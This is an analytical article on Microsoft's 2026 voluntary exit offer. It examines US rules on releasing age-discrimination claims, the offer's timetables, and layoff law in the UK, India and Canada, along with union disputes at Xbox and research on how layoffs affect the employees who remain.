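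The Ninth Circuit's decisions apply in Washington state, so the stricter view matters most for Microsoft. Even under that view, the October departures look voluntary, because Microsoft has not announced that the participating teams will close, and employees who decline the offer keep their jobs. Employees face much less pressure from a possible layoff than they would from a closing date.

The answer could be different for an individual team. If a manager told 60 people that their jobs would end in January and urged them to take the package, those employees could argue they had no real choice. J. J. Keller's *Glossary of WARN terms* defines a related concept, constructive discharge, as a resignation that an employer forces through intolerable conditions, pressure or coercion. No published account of the October offer describes anything like this.

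### Conditions for waiving age claims

The 60-day rule does not explain how long Microsoft gave people to answer its offers. A more likely explanation is the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, which sets conditions for releasing claims of age discrimination. Federal law protects workers aged 40 and over from such discrimination. If an employer wants them to give up their right to sue over it, the release must meet several requirements:

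- The release must be in clear language and refer specifically to rights under the federal age discrimination law.
- The employee must receive something of value beyond what the employer already owes.
- The employer must advise the employee in writing to consult a lawyer.
- In a group exit program, the employee must have at least 45 days to consider the agreement. In an individual case, the minimum is 21 days.
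- After signing, the employee must have seven days to revoke.

For a group program, the employer must also disclose which part of the company the program covers, who is eligible and what time limits apply. The employer must list the job titles and ages of the people eligible or selected, and the ages of those in the same job classification or organizational unit who are not. An employee can use this information to check whether the program disproportionately affects older workers.

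These conditions apply to group layoffs as well as buyouts, so asking for volunteers doesn't exempt Microsoft from them. An employee who refuses to sign in a layoff still loses their job, while one who refuses a buyout stays employed and has no dismissal to sue over.

An employer that does not meet the legal conditions for a release can pay for one and still face a lawsuit. Dolores Oubre, who worked for the power company Entergy, accepted voluntary severance after a poor performance rating. Entergy gave her 14 days to decide and no time to revoke, and its release did not specifically mention age claims. She received $6,258 and then sued for age discrimination. In 1998, the US Supreme Court ruled that the release did not block her claim, even though she had kept the money.

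### The spring and October timetables

In the spring, GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package* reported that eligible employees had 30 days to decide. That period apparently covered only the first step, as it seems too short for a group release. Avier Advisors' *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Program* (2026) gives one deadline for choosing to take part and another, two weeks later, for signing the separation agreement and release.

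| | Voluntary Retirement Program | Voluntary Exit Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Employees receive details | 7 May 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Deadline to opt in | 8 June | No separate deadline reported |
| Deadline to sign | 22 June | 9 December (reported) |
| Time from details to signing deadline | 46 days | 44 days, or 45 counting 26 October |
| Last day to revoke | 29 June | 16 December, if signed on 9 December |
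| Departure | 2 July | 31 December |

The spring dates fit the law well, giving employees 46 days before the signing deadline and another seven to change their minds. The waiver rules were relevant to everyone in the US-only pool because the age-plus-service rule made it almost impossible to qualify before the mid-forties. Employees who did not opt in by 8 June had only about a month to consider the offer, but they gave up no legal claims.

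Microsoft's October offer appears to follow the same pattern. KIRO 7's *Microsoft offers 'voluntary exit offer' for thousands of employees* (2026) reported that eligible staff would receive details of their offer by email on 26 October. Ingham relays a signing deadline of 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 9 December, followed by seven days to revoke. An employee who signs at the last minute can change their mind until 16 December, about two weeks before leaving.

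The match suggests that Microsoft designed the schedule around the age-claim rules, but Microsoft has not explained the dates or published the October agreement. Other employers use similar timetables. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Voluntary Retirement Incentive Program Timeline* (2024), for example, gave applicants up to 45 days to consider an agreement and seven to revoke it.

The 45-day period that began in October may also be too short. The period runs from the employer's final offer, and courts usually leave out the first day when they count, so a full 45 days from 26 October would end on 10 December, one day after the reported deadline. Microsoft may be counting 26 October as the first day, or some individual agreements may give a later deadline. If neither is true, an employee over 40 could argue that the release of age claims is invalid. GeekWire had earlier reported a deadline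 in the first week of December, which Ingham also mentions. That deadline would have left even less time.

The waiver rules don't require the same schedule for younger employees or for staff outside the US. But a single deadline is easier to run and gives colleagues on the same team the same amount of time to decide.

The two timetables also suggest that Microsoft did not treat either buyout as a layoff requiring notice. In October, the offer came 66 days before the departure date, which would satisfy a 60-day rule. But in the spring, employees received their details only 56 days before they left.

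### The UK, India and Canada

In the UK, volunteers can count toward the threshold for collective consultation. An employer must consult employee representatives if it proposes to make at least 20 people redundant (lay them off) at one establishment within 90 days. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more. In a 2007 case about the bus maker Optare, the Employment Appeal Tribunal counted three volunteers along with 17 compulsory redundancies, which met the threshold of 20.

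Optare asked for volunteers as part of a redundancy plan. Microsoft has not announced redundancies alongside the October offer, and someone who leaves by genuine mutual agreement has not been dismissed. Whether the volunteers count would therefore depend on whether Microsoft is proposing to cut jobs and how their employment ends.

The number of UK departures could matter. Ingham cites a Sky News report that Microsoft has about 6,000 UK employees. If 27 percent of them were eligible, the same share as worldwide, uptake of 3 to 5 percent would mean roughly 50 to 80 departures, many of which could be at one establishment. UK employees can't normally sign away statutory employment claims without advice from an independent adviser, so an American-style release would not be enough.

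India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, excludes voluntary retirement from its definition of retrenchment, the Indian legal term for most layoffs. In Canada, the rules for most private employers vary by province. Ontario requires at least eight weeks' notice when an employer terminates 50 or more employees at one establishment within four weeks.

### Which lawsuits a buyout prevents

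Someone who loses a job in a layoff can ask why the company kept a colleague instead. That risk is the reason for the individual evaluations that the lawyer Domenique Camacho Moran described to Munis. The employer may need a separate, defensible answer for each of the hundreds of people it laid off. Moran's firm represents large employers, so she sees the issue mainly from their side, but employees' lawyers would look for the same weaknesses in a company's reasons.

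A buyout avoids most of these disputes, but not every legal risk. For example, an employee could challenge an organization head's decision to exclude a team if that decision was based on race or sex. Such a claim would be harder to value than one over a dismissal, because the employee has lost the chance of a package but still has a job.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that federal age discrimination law does not stop an employer from favoring older workers over younger ones, so the spring program's open use of age carried less risk than it might seem. A program that paid people less because they were older would be much harder to defend.

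Some US courts have also allowed claims against employers that misled staff about a better retirement package they were already seriously considering. Employees who took Microsoft's spring package have little reason to complain about the October offer, because its terms were generally less generous. Someone who resigned in September without a package would have a stronger case if Microsoft had falsely told them that no offer was coming, but nobody has reported that it did.

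A release can't waive claims over events that happen after the employee signs, and it can't stop someone from filing a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination laws. Employees who decline the buyout don't sign a release, so they keep all their claims if Microsoft lays them off later.

Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, a US government contractor, faced that situation in the 1990s. About 100 employees accepted a buyout, but Knolls still had to cut about 30 more jobs. Managers scored the remaining staff on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and added points for years of service. Of the 31 people Knolls laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old, and 28 of the 31 sued. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that Knolls had to prove it had used reasonable factors other than age to choose whom to lay off, even though a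 buyout had already reduced the number of layoffs.

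## Trust and morale among those who stay

Most of Microsoft's employees kept their jobs through every round of cuts. They learned about the cuts mainly from executives' memos, and the job losses came much later in some memos than in others.

### What executives told staff

Nadella told staff in the second paragraph of his 17 July 2014 memo that Microsoft would cut up to 18,000 jobs. Stephen Elop, who wrote to the devices group the same day, opened with "Hello there" and spent about ten paragraphs on phones and strategy before telling staff that an estimated 12,500 of them would lose their jobs. The journalist Kevin Roose annotated Elop's memo for New York magazine, which called it "hilariously bad" in the headline. Elop did tell staff what would happen at each site, which Nadella did not do in his January 2023 memo.

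In that memo, Nadella announced the 10,000 job cuts in the third paragraph and promised to "act transparently". The evening before, Microsoft had hosted a private Sting concert for about 50 guests in Davos, Switzerland, according to The Wall Street Journal. In May 2023, Nadella told the salaried employees who remained that they would get no raises that year.

Nadella wrote to all staff about the 9,000 job cuts on 24 July 2025, about three weeks after the layoffs. He opened the memo by saying they had been weighing heavily on him, and acknowledged that they seemed at odds with Microsoft's success. He also pointed out that total headcount had barely changed. That may have reassured people worried about the company's health, but it also meant that Microsoft was hiring while dismissing their colleagues.

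CNBC reported that at a staff meeting that September, an employee described the company as colder and less empathetic than it used to be. Nadella accepted the criticism and said leaders could do better. One employee's comment can't show how widespread the feeling was, but Nadella's answer suggests he did not think it was unusual. Microsoft surveys its staff regularly but has not published results that would let outsiders compare morale before and after each round.

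In her July 2026 memo, Coleman gave the number of job cuts, 4,800, in the second paragraph. She asked staff to check in on colleagues who were leaving and help them find work. She told those who remained that there were "more changes ahead" and that other parts of the business would need to make similar ones. "Each time," she wrote, they could hold the company to making the decisions its customers needed and supporting the people affected. Her memo was more candid than the earlier ones, but she told employees to expect further cuts without saying when or where.

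Coleman's October memo had a very different tone. She wrote of giving employees "more ways" to "shape their next chapter", in the text Millward quotes, and of helping people build skills and find new jobs inside Microsoft. A voluntary offer makes such a message easier to write. The employment lawyer Moran told Fortune that it lets an employer ask for departures without criticizing anyone's work. But employees who remembered July had no reason to think Coleman had withdrawn her warning.

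### Xbox staff and their unions

The best-documented reactions come from Xbox, where many US employees belong to the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Their unions issue statements and organize protests, while employees elsewhere in Microsoft mostly complain anonymously or not at all. The public record therefore overrepresents a division that has had unusually heavy cuts.

The unions had asked for protection before the July 2026 layoffs. *Xbox Unions Have Asked To Negotiate Layoff Terms For Months* (Valentine, 2026) reported on 30 June that they were still uninformed after months of negotiations. One of the workers' complaints was, "We understand that businesses have to business, but the uncertainty is maddening." Conditt (2026) had described similar demands a day earlier in *Layoffs looming, Xbox union members argue for transparency and good-faith bargaining*.

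The union at Bethesda, which makes the *Fallout* and *Elder Scrolls* games, called the 6 July layoffs a "stressful annual routine" (Lowry, *Xbox layoffs from Microsoft have become a "stressful annual routine"*, 2026). Bethesda's parent, ZeniMax, lost 440 jobs. Union members planned marches in four cities (Lowry, *Bethesda is taking a stand against Microsoft's Xbox layoffs next week*, 2026).

Dozens of workers protested outside the offices of id Software, another ZeniMax studio, in Richardson, Texas, on 15 July. By late August, more than 800 people had joined rallies in the US and Canada, according to the Communications Workers of America's *Save Our Game Workers* (2026). The count is the union's own and includes supporters who did not work for Microsoft.

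The union also rejected one of Microsoft's usual reasons for layoffs, that they remove layers of management. Phil Spencer had given Xbox staff that reason a year earlier, but the union said Bethesda had lost "dozens of programmers, artists, designers and testers", according to the games site GamesRadar+. Employees who hear that reason and then see programmers leave may be less inclined to believe the next reason Microsoft gives.

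The July announcement did not end the uncertainty either. *Union workers rally against Xbox layoffs, fight for protections at Richardson protest* (DeMotte, 2026) reported that Xbox had eliminated 1,600 jobs at once and would cut 3,200 in total over the following year. GamingBolt's *Microsoft is Providing a "Voluntary Exit Offer" to Around 60,000 Employees* likewise reports that Asha Sharma, who runs Xbox, confirmed another 1,600 cuts before the financial year ends in June 2027. Xbox has since laid off 268 people, but it is unclear whether these cuts are part of the second 1,600.

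US law generally requires an employer to bargain with a recognized union over at least the effects of a layoff, such as severance and the order in which people leave. Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating* reports that the CWA accused Microsoft of including more than 400 unionized game workers in the layoffs without negotiating, and asked the National Labor Relations Board to intervene. No ruling on the accusation has been reported, but the dispute is a setback for a relationship that had been unusually good for the industry, since Microsoft had promised in 2022 to stay neutral when game workers organized.

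Microsoft would probably have to bargain with the CWA before including unionized employees in the October offer, because an employer normally can't negotiate pay or severance directly with employees whom a union represents. Xbox is taking part, but no published account shows whether its unionized staff received the offer on the same terms as everyone else. Output Lag's *Xbox staff are among 60,000 Microsoft employees offered a buyout* (2026) notes that Microsoft has not disclosed how many Xbox employees are eligible.

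### Research on employees who remain

Layoffs are often followed by resignations. Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs*, compared layoffs with later resignation rates at about 200 companies. They estimated that 10.4 percent of employees would resign in a year at a company with no layoffs, compared with about 13 percent at a company that had laid off 0.5 percent of its staff and 15.5 percent at one that had laid off 10 percent.

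Even a very small layoff therefore came with most of the increase. If Microsoft's resignation rate rose by 2.6 percentage points after July 2026, about 5,700 more of its remaining 218,000 employees would leave within a year. That is more than the 4,800 jobs it cut. The real number may be much lower, because Trevor and Nyberg studied companies in an earlier and probably better job market. Companies in trouble may also lose staff for reasons unrelated to their layoffs.

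Trevor and Nyberg found that layoffs were less strongly linked to resignations at companies with certain personnel practices, including formal grievance procedures. Resignations therefore seem to depend on how a company treats its staff before and after a layoff, as well as on how many people it dismisses.

In *Downsizing Effects on Survivors* (2010), Carl Maertz and colleagues used survey data from a national sample of 13,683 US employees. People whose employer had laid off colleagues felt less secure and less attached to the organization than people at employers that had not downsized, and they were more likely to be thinking of leaving. Because the survey did not follow the same people over time, some of the difference may have existed before the layoffs.

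Employees don't seem to get used to layoffs. *Repeated Downsizing Contact* (Sarah Moore, Leon Grunberg and Edward Greenberg, 2004) studied more than 1,000 employees of a large US manufacturer that had been through several rounds of layoffs. Those with more exposure to layoffs reported less job security, more symptoms of depression and a stronger intention to quit. The Bethesda union described this situation, and Microsoft had large layoffs in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

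A field experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Measuring the Indirect Effects of Adverse Employer Behaviour on Worker Productivity*, Matthias Heinz and colleagues (2020) hired people to work two shifts in a call center and laid some of them off between the shifts. The remaining workers were 12 percent less productive than the comparison groups, even though their own jobs had not changed. The researchers found signs that workers were reacting to what they saw as unfair treatment rather than to doubts about the job or its managers. A two-shift job is very different from a career at Microsoft, with salary, stock and promotions to protect, so the effect may not be the same size there.

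### Do buyouts do less harm?

If unfairness is part of the problem, a buyout should cause less of it, because nobody sees a colleague forced out. Joel Brockner and colleagues (2004), in *Perceived Control as an Antidote to the Negative Effects of Layoffs*, found that layoffs did less damage to the commitment and performance of survivors who felt they had more control. Employees who turn down a buyout have had at least some control. But Brockner and colleagues did not test buyouts, so their findings support this reasoning only indirectly.

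Few studies compare voluntary and compulsory job cuts directly. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Alternative Strategies for Cut-Back Management* (1980), Leonard Greenhalgh and Robert McKersie compared layoffs in New York State's government with attrition, in which an employer leaves jobs empty as people resign or retire. They concluded that attrition was more cost-effective. Layoffs saved money faster but had hidden costs, including lower productivity among the staff who remained. Attrition is gentler than Microsoft's offer in one respect, because the employer doesn't have to ask anyone to consider leaving.

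Evidence on organizational performance is less favorable to voluntary departures. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw, 2013) combined 110 independent correlations from earlier research. Higher rates of voluntary departure and of job cuts were both weakly correlated with lower performance, at −0.15 and −0.17 respectively. The voluntary departures were mostly ordinary resignations rather than buyouts, and poor performance may cause departures as well as result from them. Still, if voluntary departures were nearly harmless to an organization, the two correlations should differ more.

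*Increasing Commitment After Downsizing* (Ola Bergström and Rebecka Arman, 2017) describes a Swedish company where employees became more committed after a reduction that relied on voluntary departures. The company also involved its staff closely in the process, which may have mattered as much as the choice to leave, and a single case can't separate the two effects.

The evidence therefore reasonably supports the idea that employees see buyouts as fairer than layoffs, and perceived fairness affects how people behave afterward. But research has not established that buyouts do less harm overall to productivity or retention. An employer that uses both buyouts and layoffs may also lose much of the benefit. If the pattern Trevor and Nyberg found applies to Microsoft, avoiding layoffs altogether would reduce resignations far more than cutting 4,800 jobs instead of 9,000, however much the spring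 retirements contributed to that difference.

### Teams that lose volunteers

A team that loses people through the October offer has some advantages over one that loses them in a layoff. The volunteers work until 31 December and can explain unfinished projects to their colleagues. They also have good reason to leave on friendly terms. In July, by contrast, Xbox cut its first 1,600 jobs with immediate effect.

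The handover may still be short. Someone who signs at the deadline can withdraw until about two weeks before leaving, and a careful manager may not want to reassign that person's work until that right expires. Those last two weeks include the Christmas holidays. If a team of 20 loses three people and keeps all its projects, each of the other 17 has to do about 18 percent more work until replacements arrive.

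The loss of experience may matter more than the number of people who leave. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out in April that Microsoft had already lost a lot of institutional knowledge through departures, including those of Phil Spencer and Rajesh Jha, who had run its main software products. Some senior people had retired, and others had joined competitors such as Google and Anthropic. Thousands of long-serving employees then left through the spring program. A team that managed without one veteran in July may find it much harder to manage without a second in December.

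The commentator Dare Obasanjo, in posts that Tsai collected, argued that Microsoft's approach prolongs the disruption because teams lose people to the buyout and may then lose more to layoffs. The dates partly support this. Employees had to wait more than six weeks to learn which colleagues would accept, and Xbox staff can expect more job cuts by June. But layoffs can also be slow. In 2014, Nadella expected that notifying most of those affected would take up to six months.

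### Staff who received an offer and staff who did not

Obasanjo also wrote that it is "a huge hit to morale" to be one of 60,000 people whom the company is apparently willing to lose. This is one person's opinion, and Microsoft could answer that the offer was not a judgment of any individual, since entire organizations took part and performance was not a factor. Employees may still notice that security staff did not receive the offer.

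About 163,000 employees received no offer. Some may feel more valued. Others may have wanted to leave and now have to resign without severance, while colleagues at the same level are paid to go. Coleman told staff that there was "no one-size-fits-all approach", but she did not explain why particular teams were included or excluded. In research on workplace fairness, people generally accept an unfavorable decision more readily when they understand how their employer made it. Publishing the reasons for each exclusion might have helped, although it could also have revealed which teams Microsoft considers less important.

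Employees' options also depend on where they work. Arkane Lyon, a French game studio owned by Microsoft, may close, which puts about 217 jobs at risk. Its staff can't take the October offer, which covers four countries but not France. They do have a legal right to consultation that most of their American colleagues lack. GamingBolt reports that Microsoft has extended its consultation with the studio's works council, the body that represents staff, until 13 December while it looks for a partner.

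### How voluntary is the offer?

Eligible employees can ignore the email and keep working, and the published terms don't penalize them for doing so. Microsoft expects more than 95 percent of them to stay. It is probably not trying to frighten people into leaving, since Hood's message was that few would want to.

The terms don't put much financial pressure on anyone either. According to MK, Microsoft told The Register that it does not classify the program as a buyout, because it pays no incentive beyond standard severance. It is still a buyout in the ordinary sense, since Microsoft is paying people to leave. MK also cites a report on the offer documents that says employees up to level 67 get the same rates of base pay as people laid off in July. Because the package matches standard severance, fear of a layoff alone gives most employees no financial reason to accept it, as the decision model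 showed.

The argument against calling the offer "voluntary" is that employees who decline it may be laid off anyway. Windows Central pointed out that layoffs followed the April program within three months. Coleman had warned of further changes, and Hood had forecast that headcount would continue to fall. Output Lag reports that the company said more layoffs remain an option, depending on business conditions, though it does not quote anyone directly.

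Obasanjo went further, claiming that Microsoft needs 18,000 people to leave and will lay people off if they don't. That figure assumes the same 30 percent uptake as in the spring and contradicts Microsoft's forecast. There is no evidence that Microsoft has such a target. Obasanjo also described a manager who advised a highly rated employee to take the spring retirement package. The story is second-hand, and the manager may have been giving a warning or sincerely recommending generous terms. But if many managers gave similar advice in October, that would weaken Microsoft's claim that employees are free to choose.

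Microsoft replies that it tries to avoid layoffs. Coleman wrote in July that the company had moved more than 4,000 people into new roles over the past year and was working on "alternative solutions to job eliminations". That number is not far below the 4,800 jobs it cut that day. But Coleman did not say how many of the 4,000 would otherwise have been laid off, or whether their new jobs had similar pay and seniority. The 500 people who moved in July equal only about a tenth of the jobs eliminated that month.

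Microsoft could have given a stronger assurance, as Volkswagen did in December 2024 when it agreed with its labor representatives to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 without compulsory layoffs. Employees there know that declining a package won't lead to a layoff before then. Microsoft has given no such guarantee, even for a few months. It may want to keep its options open in a fast-changing business, but this leaves employees to decide without knowing its plans.

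The offer is voluntary in that employees decide whether to leave in December, but those who stay can't decide whether their jobs will still exist next summer. For most of the eligible employees, the risk of losing their job later is probably modest, and the choice is real. The choice is more constrained at Xbox, where Microsoft had already announced further job cuts before it asked for volunteers.
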